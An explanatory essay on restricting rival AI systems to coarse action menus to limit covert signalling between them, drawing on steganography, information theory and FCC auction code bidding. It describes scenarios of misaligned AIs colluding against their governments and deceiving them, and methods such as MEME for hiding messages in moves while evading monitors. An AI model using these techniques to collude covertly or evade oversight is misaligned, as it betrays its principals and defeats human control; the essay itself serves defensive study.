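# Restricting rival AI systems to coarse menus of actions to limit covert communication

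## What channel remains when rival AIs can see only each other's moves?

An action menu is a fixed list of things an AI system may do. For example, a menu might limit a procurement system to ordering 0, 50 or 100 interceptor missiles on the first Monday of the month. Without the menu, the system could order 73 on a Thursday afternoon. A menu is coarse when its options are few and far apart. One reason to impose a coarse menu is to limit how much the system can communicate to an adversary's AI through its choices.

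Two hostile states might each rely on an AI system to draft its negotiating offers, buy its weapons and advise on the alert level of its forces. Each system's principal, the party whose interests it ought to serve, is its government. The systems cannot send each other messages, but each watches what the other side does and recommends a response. If the two systems aim to help each other rather than their governments, they can communicate only through their moves.

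Parts of this scenario already exist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, cites planning tools that Palantir has built on language models for military use and the US Defense Department's evaluations of such models. Much of the worry about these systems is that they will fight too readily. In one set of simulations the survey describes, AI agents ran eight nations, and all five language models tested showed some form of escalation even when peaceful options were available. Collusion is the opposite problem, in which rival systems cooperate in ways that harm their principals.

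### Why systems on opposing sides might cooperate

Collusion usually means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Economists call it explicit when the parties communicate, and tacit when they sustain coordination by watching and responding to each other's moves, with no explicit agreement. Supposed rivals that coordinate for their own benefit form a cartel, and two AI systems on opposite sides of a conflict could form one. Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may break down for AI systems, whose communication can look very different from ours.

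A cartel could leave both AI systems better off than a war would. Suppose each system wants control of resources for its own purposes, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 0.4 of the total to each system, while a quiet even split is worth 0.5. Room for a deal disappears only if the two systems' goals are exact opposites, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Governments also prefer a settlement to a war, and a faithful AI adviser would help them find one. The danger arises when both systems put something ahead of their principals and the settlement comes out of the principals' share.

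The best-known version is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese systems have different goals but agree in 2028 to support each other against the humans. Each then convinces its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The American military responds by letting AI systems act without human approval, so the public rivalry suits both systems. A year later they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor embodies a compromise between two misaligned systems that did not want to fight each other, but the governments believe it will serve their countries.

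In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three systems divide up outer space. The Chinese system gets half, while a fugitive American system and the one the US government still runs get a quarter each. The US government's system reports the whole discussion to the White House. The other two tell their host governments about the accompanying arms control treaty but not the division of space.

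These are stories whose writers chose the premises, so they show that a deal between rival AIs is coherent, but not how likely one is. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project commented that before reading the second scenario, he had not carefully considered how two misaligned systems in that position would approach cooperation. That scenario also gives its systems a direct, unmonitored connection, so a reader could reasonably conclude that cutting the connection would solve the problem.

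Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI safety for decades, is more optimistic about preventing collusion in general. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he lists conditions that make collusion easier: few actors, similar actors, free communication, and repeated decisions whose results everyone can observe. He argues that designers can reverse these conditions by using many diverse systems with conflicting roles, narrow channels between them, and one-off decisions. But Drexler is describing question-answering systems that a single developer can arrange as it likes. Two hostile states have only two systems, a long series of decisions, and moves that both sides can see. A familiar objection to Drexler is that systems much cleverer than their overseers will find some way to cooperate that the overseers missed, and this is most plausible with so few players. The only one of his remedies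 the states can still use is to constrain communication. A coarse menu is meant to extend that constraint from messages to moves.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the problem of covert communication its standard form in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. The warden reads every message he carries between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan inside messages that look innocent.

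According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons used the prison as a cover story because he wanted academics to work on a nuclear arms control problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted sensors inside the other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might be allowed to report how many missiles were present but not where they were, and the host country had to worry that the foreign equipment would hide the locations in the permitted report.

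*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how little freedom a sensor needs to send a hidden message. The host has a key that decrypts every report, so it can check that each one contains only the agreed reading. Suppose two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same reading. The sensor sends the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The host decrypts either one, finds the correct reading and lets it through. The intended receiver knows both encryption keys, so it can encrypt the reading both ways, see which version arrived and learn one extra bit.

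A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry reliably, measured in bits per move or per unit of time. Hidden channels can carry more than one bit per report. Simmons later described digital signature schemes in which the hidden channel carried as much as the open one.

Moves can carry hidden information in the same way. Suppose a navy could send its patrol through the northern strait or the southern one, and both routes serve equally well. The government sees a sensible patrol either way, but the rival's AI also sees which route was chosen. That choice is a costless signal, a variation in a move that informs an observer without making the move worse for the sender. An action-based channel is any path for information that runs through observed moves instead of messages, and every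 pair of equally good moves adds to the information it can carry.

The prison analogy understates the difficulty in one respect. A sensor cannot change how many missiles are in the silo, so a message can be hidden only in the parts of its transmission that the count does not determine. An AI system chooses its own move, so it can pick a slightly worse one to send a message that matters enough.

In the analogy, the prisoners can collude only if they share a secret code before the warden separates them. Rival systems that enemies built in secret presumably have no such code, but it is unclear how much protection that gives. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a way for the sending prisoner to hide a message encrypted with the receiver's public key. The prisoners then don't need to meet beforehand, as long as the warden only reads messages and does not alter them. Hammond and colleagues report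 experiments in which language models passed hidden messages more successfully when they shared background knowledge that their overseer lacked. Two systems that learned from much the same text might share a good deal of such knowledge.

### Why rewording and disconnection do not reach the moves

A warden can alter messages as well as read them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had suspected that the choice of word might be a code, and the reply suggests he was right. Rewording works when the warden can cleanly separate what a message has to convey from the ways it could vary, so that he can preserve the content and scramble the rest. When he cannot separate them, he can add noise to slow the covert channel, but he cannot be sure of closing it.

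Results are mixed even for text, which is easy to paraphrase. Hammond and colleagues suggest rewording a model's output while preserving its meaning, but they add that watermarks, which are statistical marks hidden in generated text, survive rewording surprisingly well. In the hidden-message experiments, GPT-4 got a covert message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The skill grew with general ability, and both models are now several generations old.

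Moves are even harder to rephrase than messages. A government can reword its system's diplomatic note and keep the meaning, but sending five frigates instead of four changes the cost, the risk and the other side's response.

Rounding is the closest thing to paraphrasing a move. Anderson and Petitcolas observe that when several messages have an equivalent effect, a compression scheme can pick one and discard the rest, which removes any information hidden in the choice between them. A menu does this to actions by replacing every order for 75 to 125 missiles with an order for 100. The exact number within that range can no longer carry a message, but the menu also removes the choice between 90 and 100, even if that difference matters to the defence of a city.

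Cutting network links does even less. It stops messages, but the rival can still see deployments by satellite and read offers through its negotiators. A state also wouldn't want to hide the enemy's actions from its own system, since an air-defence adviser that cannot detect aircraft is useless. A government could delay the information its system receives or make it less precise, but the system's advice would then be slower and worse.

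Some evidence from commerce suggests that algorithms can collude just by observing each other's moves. Around 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms that used data about competitors, among other inputs. Hammond and colleagues summarise an investigation which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and they read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. However, petrol prices change far more often than military postures, so the algorithms had many more chances to learn each other's habits than two defence systems would get.

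### Where a move can hold information

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent a program from leaking its user's data. He called paths that were not intended to transfer information covert channels. He also recognized that legitimate outputs could leak data, such as a service's bill, because the amount charged can encode information. A rival's moves resemble the bill because the other side has to see them, and their designers meant them for a purpose other than carrying offers between machines.

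Covert messages can be hidden outside the content of an output. In his university lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov distinguishes timing channels, which carry information through when something happens rather than what happens. Moves in a conflict offer at least six places to hide information, and each needs its own restriction.

| Where the information sits | Example | Restriction | What remains |
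|---|---|---|---|
| Which option | Inspecting a cargo ship or turning it back | A short list of standard options | The choice among listed options |
| How much | An order for 73 missiles | Rounding to fixed quantities | The choice between one step and the next |
| When | A reply after 41 minutes | Fixed times for action | The choice of round |
| Against which target | One of thirty similar depots | Targets that people fix in advance | Little, if the system has no part in the choice |
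| In what order | Sanctions on steel, then on grain | Batching, which holds actions back and releases them together | The order of whole batches |
| Whether to act at all | A patrol that stays in port | A compulsory action in every round | The choice of action |

The channel in the last row is hard to close. Forcing a system to act in every round would stop it from signalling by silence, but few governments would want a rule that compels military action on schedule. Adding "do nothing" to the menu instead gives the system one more option that can carry a message. A system can also substitute one of the six places for another. If it can no longer vary the size of an order, it can vary the day, so a menu that fixes quantities but leaves timing free may achieve very little.

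Residual capacity is the capacity for covert communication that remains after all the restrictions, and most of it comes from the choice among menu items. It cannot fall to zero while the system still makes any decision that the other side can see.

Some coordination needs no channel. Hammond and colleagues note that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Two systems with similar training might each work out that the other will hold back, and so hold back too, without either signalling. A menu can affect this kind of coordination only through the options it offers.

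### What stands in for a direct test

Nobody appears to have tried coarse menus on rival AI systems in a conflict. The closest work is in economics. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding by Cartea and co-authors that a coarser grid of permitted prices can hinder collusion between sellers, and they say research on preventing AI collusion has covered only a narrow range of economic settings. Experiments with pricing algorithms are relevant because the software learns from a rival's moves, but it is much simpler than a current language model and has no information beyond its market.

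Auctions provide the evidence closest in form to this problem. Human bidders have hidden messages in the last digits of their bids, which is known as code bidding, and auctioneers have responded by making them pick amounts from a list. Regulated markets have also imposed coarse prices and fixed trading times, but for other reasons. Computer security has ways to measure leaks, usually on machines whose owner can inspect and change everything, and control theory has results on how well a controller performs when its actions are coarse. Two hostile states would lack the central authority that sets the rules for everyone in auctions, regulated markets and secure computers, so each would have to restrict its own system while guessing what the other had done.

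## How many bits does a move carry, and which restrictions remove them?

A choice among k options that an observer can tell apart carries at most log₂ k bits. The logarithm is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one option, which is three for 8 options and ten for 1,024. When a move has several features that vary independently, their bits add. The total over n moves is n times as large.

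Suppose an AI system can choose among 8 types of move, order any quantity from 0 to 999, act at any minute of the day and pick one of 50 targets. The type carries 3 bits, the quantity 10.0, the minute 10.5 and the target 5.6. Together, these choices allow 576 million possible moves, so each move carries about 29 bits.

Now suppose its government replaces all this with a menu of 8 fixed packages, each with its own quantity and target, and releases one package a day. The system can then send at most 3 bits a day, or 1,095 a year.

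Suppose two rival systems want to divide 30 contested regions between them. Each region goes to one side or the other, so a complete proposal takes 30 bits. Two free moves can carry it, while sending it through the menu takes ten moves and therefore ten days. A year of menu moves could carry 36 proposals, or about 137 characters of ordinary text at eight bits per character.

The table shows where the other 26 bits went, with the restrictions added one after another.

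| Restriction | Bits removed | Bits left per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.1 |
| Release at one fixed time each day | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| Only eight permitted quantities | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| Officials choose the target | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| One fixed quantity for each type of move | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Beyond this point, removing each further bit requires halving the menu. Cutting it from 8 packages to 4 removes only one of the system's three bits, and the regional proposal then takes 15 days instead of 10. With 2 packages it takes 30 days. Only a single-item menu carries no bits. Adding "do nothing" as a ninth option to the 8-package menu raises the ceiling slightly, to 3.17 bits a day.

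The fixed release time removes more bits than the table shows, because it also limits how many moves the system makes. If the system could pick from the same 8 packages every hour, it could send 72 bits a day, more than twice what one free move carries.

All these figures are upper limits. A rival that can estimate an order only to the nearest fifty missiles gets about 4 bits from the quantity, not 10. The features may also depend on each other, since some types of move have no quantity. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, a doctoral thesis in mathematics, explains that uncertainty about a choice is greatest when all the options are equally likely, but a system that has to look normal cannot use its options equally often. Suppose a routine patrol is the right package nine days in ten, the other seven packages share the remaining days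 equally, and the system has to keep to those proportions. Its limit then falls to 0.75 bits a day, and the regional proposal takes 40 days to send.

### Many small choices at once

A menu can restrict every choice and still leave a large channel if the system makes many choices at once. If an auction permits only one bid amount per item, the amount carries no information, but bidders still decide which items to bid on. With 493 items, a number taken from American sales of radio licences, a bidder makes 493 yes-or-no choices each round, and the pattern of bids can carry up to 493 bits.

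Budgets and eligibility rules cap how much a bidder may pursue, which reduces the number of bits a move can carry, but by less than one might expect. A bidder who has to pick exactly ten of the 493 items can still send about 68 bits, more than two of the unrestricted moves in the earlier example combined.

A government could easily make the same mistake. If it wrote separate 8-item menus for its navy, its air force, its arms purchases, its sanctions and its negotiating offers, each menu would look strict, but together they would carry 15 bits a day, enough to send the regional proposal in two days. A choice between "patrol" and "no patrol" in each of the 30 regions would carry 30 bits a day. The AI could then propose the whole division in one day by patrolling the regions it wanted to keep.

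The remedy is to count the combinations of actions the system can take in a round, and to make each menu item a whole combination. A choice among eight national postures, each of which fixes every patrol and purchase for the day, carries 3 bits, however many ships and orders are involved. But with such a menu, the system can't strengthen one region without changing the others.

### What a signal costs the sender

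The formula log₂ k treats all k options alike, but they are rarely worth the same to the sender. A system can signal through the last digit of an order for 73 missiles, the final digits of a ten-million-dollar bid, or the exact minute at which it places a routine order, all without hurting its own results. Rounding and fixed release times remove these signals.

On a coarse menu, a system that wants to send a message may have to pick an item that gives it a worse result, such as sending a fleet to sea when the fleet should stay in port. It loses little if it can signal by choosing between two items of nearly equal value, like the patrols through the northern and southern straits. Two options can be worth the same even if they look very different on a map or an order form.

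*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how much reward a sender gives up to send one bit. The sender learns one of two equally likely messages, then picks an action worth 4, 3 or 0 points. A receiver sees the action and guesses the message, and a correct guess earns the pair a bonus. If the sender always takes the best action, it earns 4 points and the receiver guesses right half the time. If it takes the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, it averages 3.5 points and the receiver is always right. Sending the bit loses half a point but doubles the chance of the bonus, so the pair scores higher on average whenever the bonus is larger than 1 point. If the second-best action were worth 3.99 points, a bonus of just over 0.01 would be enough.

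This suggests improving a menu by removing one item from every nearly equal pair. The system then loses a bit it could have sent without hurting its performance, and it stays almost as competent. But a fixed list cannot exclude every tie in advance, because the pairs change. The two straits may be equivalent this week and very different next week, if a storm closes one of them.

Signals that require a worse action are also harder to start. In the same example, a sender that always takes the best action gives the receiver no reason to look for signals, so the sender has no reason to begin sending them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Two rival systems could get stuck in one, since the first to signal must take a worse action to send a message that the other may not be looking for. The amount of protection depends on the stakes, and a system that expects to gain half of 30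 regions might accept quite a few bad moves to establish communication.

### Moves that earn and inform

According to Wittur, game theorists had long studied signals that do not affect anyone's payoff. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006) introduced the first model in which the moves that carry information also determine the payoff. Two teammates play many rounds, and in each round a random state determines which moves are good. One teammate, the forecaster, knows all the future states, while the other, the agent, sees only past states and moves. The forecaster can reveal future states only through its own moves, and has to weigh the value of that information against the payoff it gives up to send it.

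The idea came from a guessing game that the same three researchers analysed earlier in *Online Matching Pennies* (2003). *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a version in which Alice and Bob each guess a coin toss and win the round only if both are right. Alice knows the whole sequence of tosses in advance, but Bob knows none of it. They can agree on a scheme beforehand, but once the game starts they can communicate only through their guesses. If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob learns nothing useful and they win half the rounds.

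Alice and Bob do better if Alice sometimes guesses wrong on purpose. In one scheme, they split the tosses into pairs, and Alice uses her guess on the first toss of each pair to tell Bob the result of the second. They always win the second toss. They win the first only when Bob happens to guess right and Alice's signal happens to match the coin, which is a one-in-four chance. Overall, they win 62.5% of rounds.

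Alice and Bob do better with groups of three, winning 70.8% of rounds. Alice announces the majority result of the next three tosses, and Bob guesses it three times. If one toss goes against the majority, Bob will guess wrong, so Alice can use her guess in that round to announce the next group's majority without giving up a round they could have won. More elaborate codes approach the upper limit for any scheme, which is 81.07%.

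The limit comes from what Gossner and colleagues call the information constraint: the agent cannot use more information than the forecaster sends. They proved that every pattern of play the team can sustain satisfies the constraint, and that the team can sustain every pattern that satisfies it. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, express it as

I(X; B) ≤ H(A | X, B),

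where X is the state, A is the forecaster's move and B is the agent's. The left side is the number of bits that the agent's move reveals about the state. The right side measures how unpredictable the forecaster's move remains to someone who already knows the state and the agent's move. If the forecaster always makes the one best move, nothing about it is unpredictable. The right side is then zero, and the agent's moves cannot follow the state at all.

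For the coin game, the best winning rate x solves

−x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3 = 1.

The 1 on the right is the single bit in each toss. The 3 is the number of ways to lose a round: only Alice is wrong, only Bob is wrong, or both are. In the best scheme these are equally common. Alice therefore guesses wrong about one time in eight even though she knows every result, and Bob is right about 87% of the time without knowing any.

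Alice's menu has two items, and a wrong choice can lose her the round. Even so, the pair closes 62% of the gap between winning half the time, as they do without communication, and always winning, as they would with perfect communication. This weakens the hope that rival systems won't coordinate when signaling can hurt their results. Cuff and Zhao showed that the best score stays the same even if Bob sees only Alice's guesses and never learns how the coin landed. They give the example of two high-speed trading systems that collude through the timing of their purchases and sales, which is close to the problem of rival AI systems.

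Alice and Bob have advantages that rival AI systems may lack. They want exactly the same thing, they agree on a code before play begins, and they have unlimited rounds in which to use it. The 81% is therefore a ceiling for ideal partners, and two systems that distrust each other and have no prior agreement would probably fall well short of it.

### A picture hidden in a game of Pong

The coin game shows what is possible in the long run, but not how a machine would do it in a complicated task. Sokota and colleagues supplied a working method. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the decision-maker is in some state and picks an action, which earns a reward and leads, partly by chance, to a new state. In their "Markov coding game", a sender receives a message unrelated to its task and then carries out the task. A receiver guesses the message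 from the record of states and actions.

The MEME method has two stages. The first trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The training rewards the policy for doing the task well and for being unpredictable, so the policy tends to randomise where several actions are about equally good. A setting called the temperature determines how much task reward the training gives up for more randomness.

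In the second stage, the message replaces some of the randomness in the sender's choice of move. Suppose the policy would go left with probability 75% and right with probability 25%, and the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender always goes left for a 0, and for a 1 it tosses a coin between left and right. Averaged over the two messages, it still goes left 75% of the time. A receiver who sees it go right knows the message is 1, while one who sees it go left thinks 0 is twice as likely as 1 and can learn more from later moves. On average, this move conveys about 0.3 bits.

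MEME repeats the procedure at every step, each time choosing the pairing of messages and actions that leaves the receiver least uncertain about the message. Finding the best pairing is computationally hard, but a fast approximation comes within one bit of the optimum.

Averaged over all possible messages, the sender takes each action exactly as often as the original policy would, so its average reward is also the same. A monitor that only compares the frequency of moves with what the policy should produce would have little evidence of communication, and Sokota and colleagues point out that the sender could deny having communicated at all. The guarantee does not hold for each message separately, because a particular message can shift the mix of actions. It also compares the sender with the randomised policy, which may itself do worse than the best possible play.

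The researchers first tested MEME on a four-by-four grid, where the sender had to walk to the opposite corner within eight steps. With 128 possible messages, a sender trained by ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed slightly more than half of them, even with a perfect receiver. MEME stayed at or near the best possible result for both reaching the corner and conveying the message.

The researchers then tested MEME on two familiar games. In Cartpole, a player balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up or down. The messages were black-and-white images of 256 pixels for Cartpole and 484 for Pong, with one bit per pixel. At suitable temperatures, MEME transmitted the images without any wrong pixels while earning the maximum score. When the researchers made some of the moves random, either the image or the score got worse.

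Both games offered two actions, neither redundant, so the sender could transmit at most one bit per step. It could still send the images because the games have many steps and, presumably, because a single push rarely decides the outcome. With a two-item menu and one move a day, sending the Pong image would take at least 484 days. Slowing the moves therefore limits covert communication at least as much as shortening the menu does. Military decisions also tend to matter more than one push of a cart, which leaves fewer free choices for hiding a message.

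The receiver also had a large advantage because it had a copy of the sender's policy. The copy showed how often the sender would normally go left in each situation and exactly how the sender paired messages with moves. A rival state's system would have to infer all this without a copy, and the experiments do not show that it could.

### When the rival sees only part of the picture

A satellite can photograph ships at sea, but not the order that sent them there. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied this situation, in which the receiver sees the states that result from the sender's actions but not the actions themselves. The capacity is the largest value of

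I(X; S⁺ | S)

that any policy can achieve. It measures how much the next state, S⁺, reveals about the action, X, to someone who knows the current state, S. Two actions with the same visible result count as one. If a rival can tell apart only four of the 8 packages on a menu, the menu carries 2 bits and not 3.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how this capacity falls as the average reward the sender must maintain rises. The calculation is a convex optimisation, which computers solve reliably. In principle, a government with a good model of its system's task could work out how many bits the system could send before its performance dropped by, say, 1%. That is more informative than counting menu items, because it distinguishes bits that barely reduce performance from those that reduce it a lot. The researchers also trained a coding scheme, Act2Comm, that sends messages reliably through actions,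 with some loss of task performance.

Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. In *Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch, 2015), the agent sees the forecaster's moves only imperfectly. Their example is a radio transmitter that uses high or low power in one time slot to tell another transmitter which of them will have good conditions in the next. Wittur let the payoff depend on two consecutive rounds, which is closer to a conflict, where today's deployment affects tomorrow's options. The most recent theory, *Information-Theoretic Meta Dynamic Programming for Signalling and Control of POMDPs* (Charalambous, Louka and Stavrou, 2026), covers a sender whose own view is incomplete. It derives equations for the fastest rate at which such a sender can signal while keeping its average cost below a set limit.

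In all this work the sender and receiver are partners with an agreed code, so the results are upper limits for rivals and show little about how close rivals would come to them. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) proved in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player, meaning how much the players' observations reveal about each other's actions, is far below the rate at which they discount the future. But their theorem concerns games with independent noise for each player and is aimed at large groups, whereas two rival AI systems are a group of two and may be very patient. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting bits does not necessarily limit harm, because capable agents can use even a single remaining bit for whatever does the most damage.

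## What happened when auctions and markets replaced free bids with a menu?

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned radio licences since 1994. At first bidders could enter any amount, and some used the amounts to send each other messages. The FCC responded by making bidders choose amounts from a menu, and later by hiding their names. Its records show how bidders behaved under each set of rules.

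The early auctions used a simultaneous ascending format, in which all the licences went on sale together and firms bid in rounds. In each round, a firm could bid on any licence it was eligible to win, as long as it beat the standing high bid by a minimum percentage. Every licence stayed open until a round passed with no new bids on any of them. After each round, the FCC announced all the bids and the bidders' names, so a firm could see who had outbid it and what else that rival was trying to buy.

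In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) examined an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. The FCC offered three licences, D, E and F, in each of 493 local markets. The 153 registered bidders made 23,157 bids over 275 rounds, and the sale raised more than $2 billion.

Bidders in such an auction can save a lot by sharing out the licences. Suppose two firms want two identical licences, and each values a second licence as much as the first. If each bids for both licences, the price rises until one firm gives up, but if each settles for one, the auction ends immediately at a price of zero. Cramton and Schwartz describe a model in which rational firms settle for one each without exchanging any message. But real licences differ in size and location, so firms also have to agree on who gets which, which is much harder without communicating.

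### A market number in the last three digits

Bids often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, but firms could specify them to the dollar. They could therefore vary the last three digits at almost no cost, and three digits are enough to identify any of 493 markets. In code bidding, firms used those digits to name a market.

US West and McLeod, for example, were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. They had pushed the price from $568,000 to $875,000 by round 59. In that round US West also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid since round 24. McLeod could work out from the last three digits that US West was punishing it in Waterloo for bidding on Rochester.

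McLeod had to bid $345,000 to take Waterloo back, $58,000 more than its earlier bid. It still bid once more for Rochester, in round 62. US West responded in round 64 by raising its Rochester bid to $1,059,000 and bidding $62,378 on another licence that McLeod held, in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod recovered Marshalltown for $69,000 but gave up Rochester. US West had also bid against McLeod in several other markets.

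Naming one market out of 493 takes 8.9 bits, and US West could send them at almost no cost. Adding $378 to a bid of $313,000 raised it by about 0.1%, and US West presumably did not expect to pay even that, since it wanted McLeod to take Waterloo back.

Bidders found other ways to use the digits. Some placed a code bid and then withdrew it, which let the rival recover its licence at the old price but still got the rival's attention. Others put the code in bids for the licence they wanted, to name the market where they would retaliate if the rival kept bidding.

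Bidders could also have innocent reasons for using unusual digits. Cramton and Schwartz counted 1,551 bids that ended in 1, and thought most of these were probably attempts to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. A firm called NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature. An overseer who saw only a list of amounts would have had trouble telling which digits were coded messages.

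Bidders could also signal through the timing and target of a bid, without putting a market number in its digits. In rounds 158 to 160, NorthCoast and NextWave were trading bids for a licence in Canton, Ohio. In round 161 NorthCoast instead bid $1,339,011 on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held since round 56. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000, which was $256,000 more than its earlier bid, and NorthCoast then won Canton. NorthCoast's Harrisburg bid was a retaliating bid, which is a bid on an item a rival wants, made to punish the rival for competing elsewhere.

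Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search for retaliation. It looked for cases in which a firm had just lost a licence to a rival and then bid on another licence the rival held, in a market where the firm had shown no recent interest. They checked 559 candidates by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of signalling, some lasting several rounds. The signaller used market numbers in 23 bouts and won the licence it wanted in 12 of them. In the other 14, it retaliated without market numbers and won 7 times.

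Retaliation therefore succeeded about half the time with or without the digits. There were few cases, and Cramton and Schwartz had to leave out ambiguous ones, but the results don't suggest that the digits were essential. AT&T sent a code bid in round 20 and then retaliated without codes for the rest of the auction, perhaps to avoid attracting the FCC's attention.

### What the signals were worth

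Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won 476 of the 1,479 licences and about 40% of the spectrum by population. They paid an average of $2.50 per person covered on the D and E licences, while the other bidders paid $4.34. The two groups paid almost the same on the F licences, which the FCC reserved for smaller firms and which attracted more competition.

Part of the gap on the D and E licences came from Sprint, which did not signal and paid an unusually high $6.16 per person. The other non-signalling bidders paid $3.58. When Cramton and Schwartz controlled for Sprint and for differences between markets, such as population growth and the number of early bidders, they estimated prices of $3.06 for signallers and $4.41 for everyone else.

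The results for individual markets were different. Cramton and Schwartz estimated how much more each licence won through signalling would have cost without it. The total loss came to between $12 million and $18 million, less than 1% of the auction's revenue. Retaliation also raised prices by about $5.5 million in the markets where firms used it as a punishment.

Cramton and Schwartz argue that the small direct loss is misleading. Firms had a reason to signal only when a rival was already driving up the price, so the markets with visible signals were unusually competitive. If a threat worked, the rival stayed away and there was no signal to observe. They compare this to price wars, which can keep prices high for years even though prices are low while the war lasts.

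This explanation is plausible, but the comparison between firms cannot prove it. For example, the six signallers may have paid less because they were better at choosing licences. Cramton and Schwartz also stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that some apparent signals may be coincidences. If they are right, someone monitoring rival AI systems could catch every visible signal and still underestimate the harm, because most of it would occur where the systems had no need to signal again.

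### Nine amounts to choose from

By the end of the 1990s the FCC had introduced click-box bidding, in which bidders picked from a short list of amounts instead of typing their own. A typical list had nine amounts, starting with the minimum acceptable bid and continuing with 1.1 times the minimum, 1.2 times the minimum and so on, after rounding. Code bidding was one reason for the change. Another was that several bidders had typed extra zeros by mistake and bid ten times what they intended.

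The menu made it much more expensive for a firm to signal a market number through its bids. A choice among nine amounts carries at most 3.2 bits, so a firm needs three bids to name one of 493 markets. If it used all nine amounts equally often, its bids would average 40% above the minimum. On a licence with a minimum bid of $300,000, that is an extra $120,000, whereas putting the number in the last three digits of a free bid adds at most $999. The sender might not have to pay the extra if the rival takes the licence back, but a high bid makes that less likely.

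Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared four large auctions held under different rules. They counted how often firms bid exactly the minimum and how often firms made a jump bid, which they defined as a bid more than 5% above the minimum. Economists have shown that jump bids can scare off rivals by signalling how much a bidder values an item.

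| Auction | Years | Permitted amounts | Bidders' names | Bids at the minimum | Jump bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block | 1995–96 | Any | Public | 51.3% | 4.3% |
| Auction 35 | 2000–01 | Nine | Public | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| AWS-1 | 2006 | Nine | Public | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 700 MHz | 2008 | One to three | Hidden | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Most of the change came from small variations. In the C block auction, 44% of all bids were above the minimum but within 5% of it, a range where a menu with 10% steps has almost no options. Many of those bids were surely meaningless, but they were also the ones bidders could use to send a message cheaply. Jump bids, which cost more, fell by about three-quarters. Their near disappearance in 2008 is little evidence of bidders' intentions, because by then the menu offered so few higher amounts.

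Bajari and Yeo also tested whether firms were bidding straightforwardly, meaning that in each round they made the minimum bids needed to win the licences they wanted at current prices. Suppose a firm bids on Dallas in one round and on Houston in the next. If it is bidding straightforwardly, Houston must have become cheaper relative to Dallas, or at least no more expensive. In general, if S₁ and S₂ are the sets of licences a firm pursues in rounds 1 and 2, and P₁ and P₂ give their total prices in those rounds, then

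P₂(S₂) − P₂(S₁) ≤ P₁(S₂) − P₁(S₁).

The test can be run without knowing what the licences are worth to the firm. But it assumes that licences are substitutes, so a firm that needs two neighbouring cities to build a network might fail it for innocent reasons.

In the first half of the C block auction, some firms failed this test in almost every round. In the 700 MHz auction, nearly all firms passed in most rounds after the 33rd. The two auctions that used a menu but made bidders' names public fell in between.

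Bajari and Yeo think the new rules probably made collusion harder, but they call their comparison a simple descriptive exercise with several limitations. The FCC changed more than the menu. The C block auction had no minimum opening bids and attracted many small firms, while much larger companies dominated the later sales. The mobile-phone industry also changed a great deal over those 12 years. Bidders may have found subtler ways to collude, or may not have been colluding in the first place.

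### Airlines lose their free signals

American regulators had already tried something similar with airline fares. Airlines filed their fares with a shared clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which distributed them to travel agents and to every other airline. Each fare had extra fields, such as the first and last dates agents could sell it and a code that pointed to a footnote.

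In a 1992 lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that airlines used these fields to negotiate. An airline could file a fare increase that would take effect in two weeks, see whether its rivals filed the same increase, and cancel it if they did not. No passenger had to see the higher price, so the proposal cost the airline nothing. An airline could also use footnote codes to link fares on two routes, and so offer to withdraw its discount on a route important to a rival if the rival withdrew its own discount on a route important to the airline.

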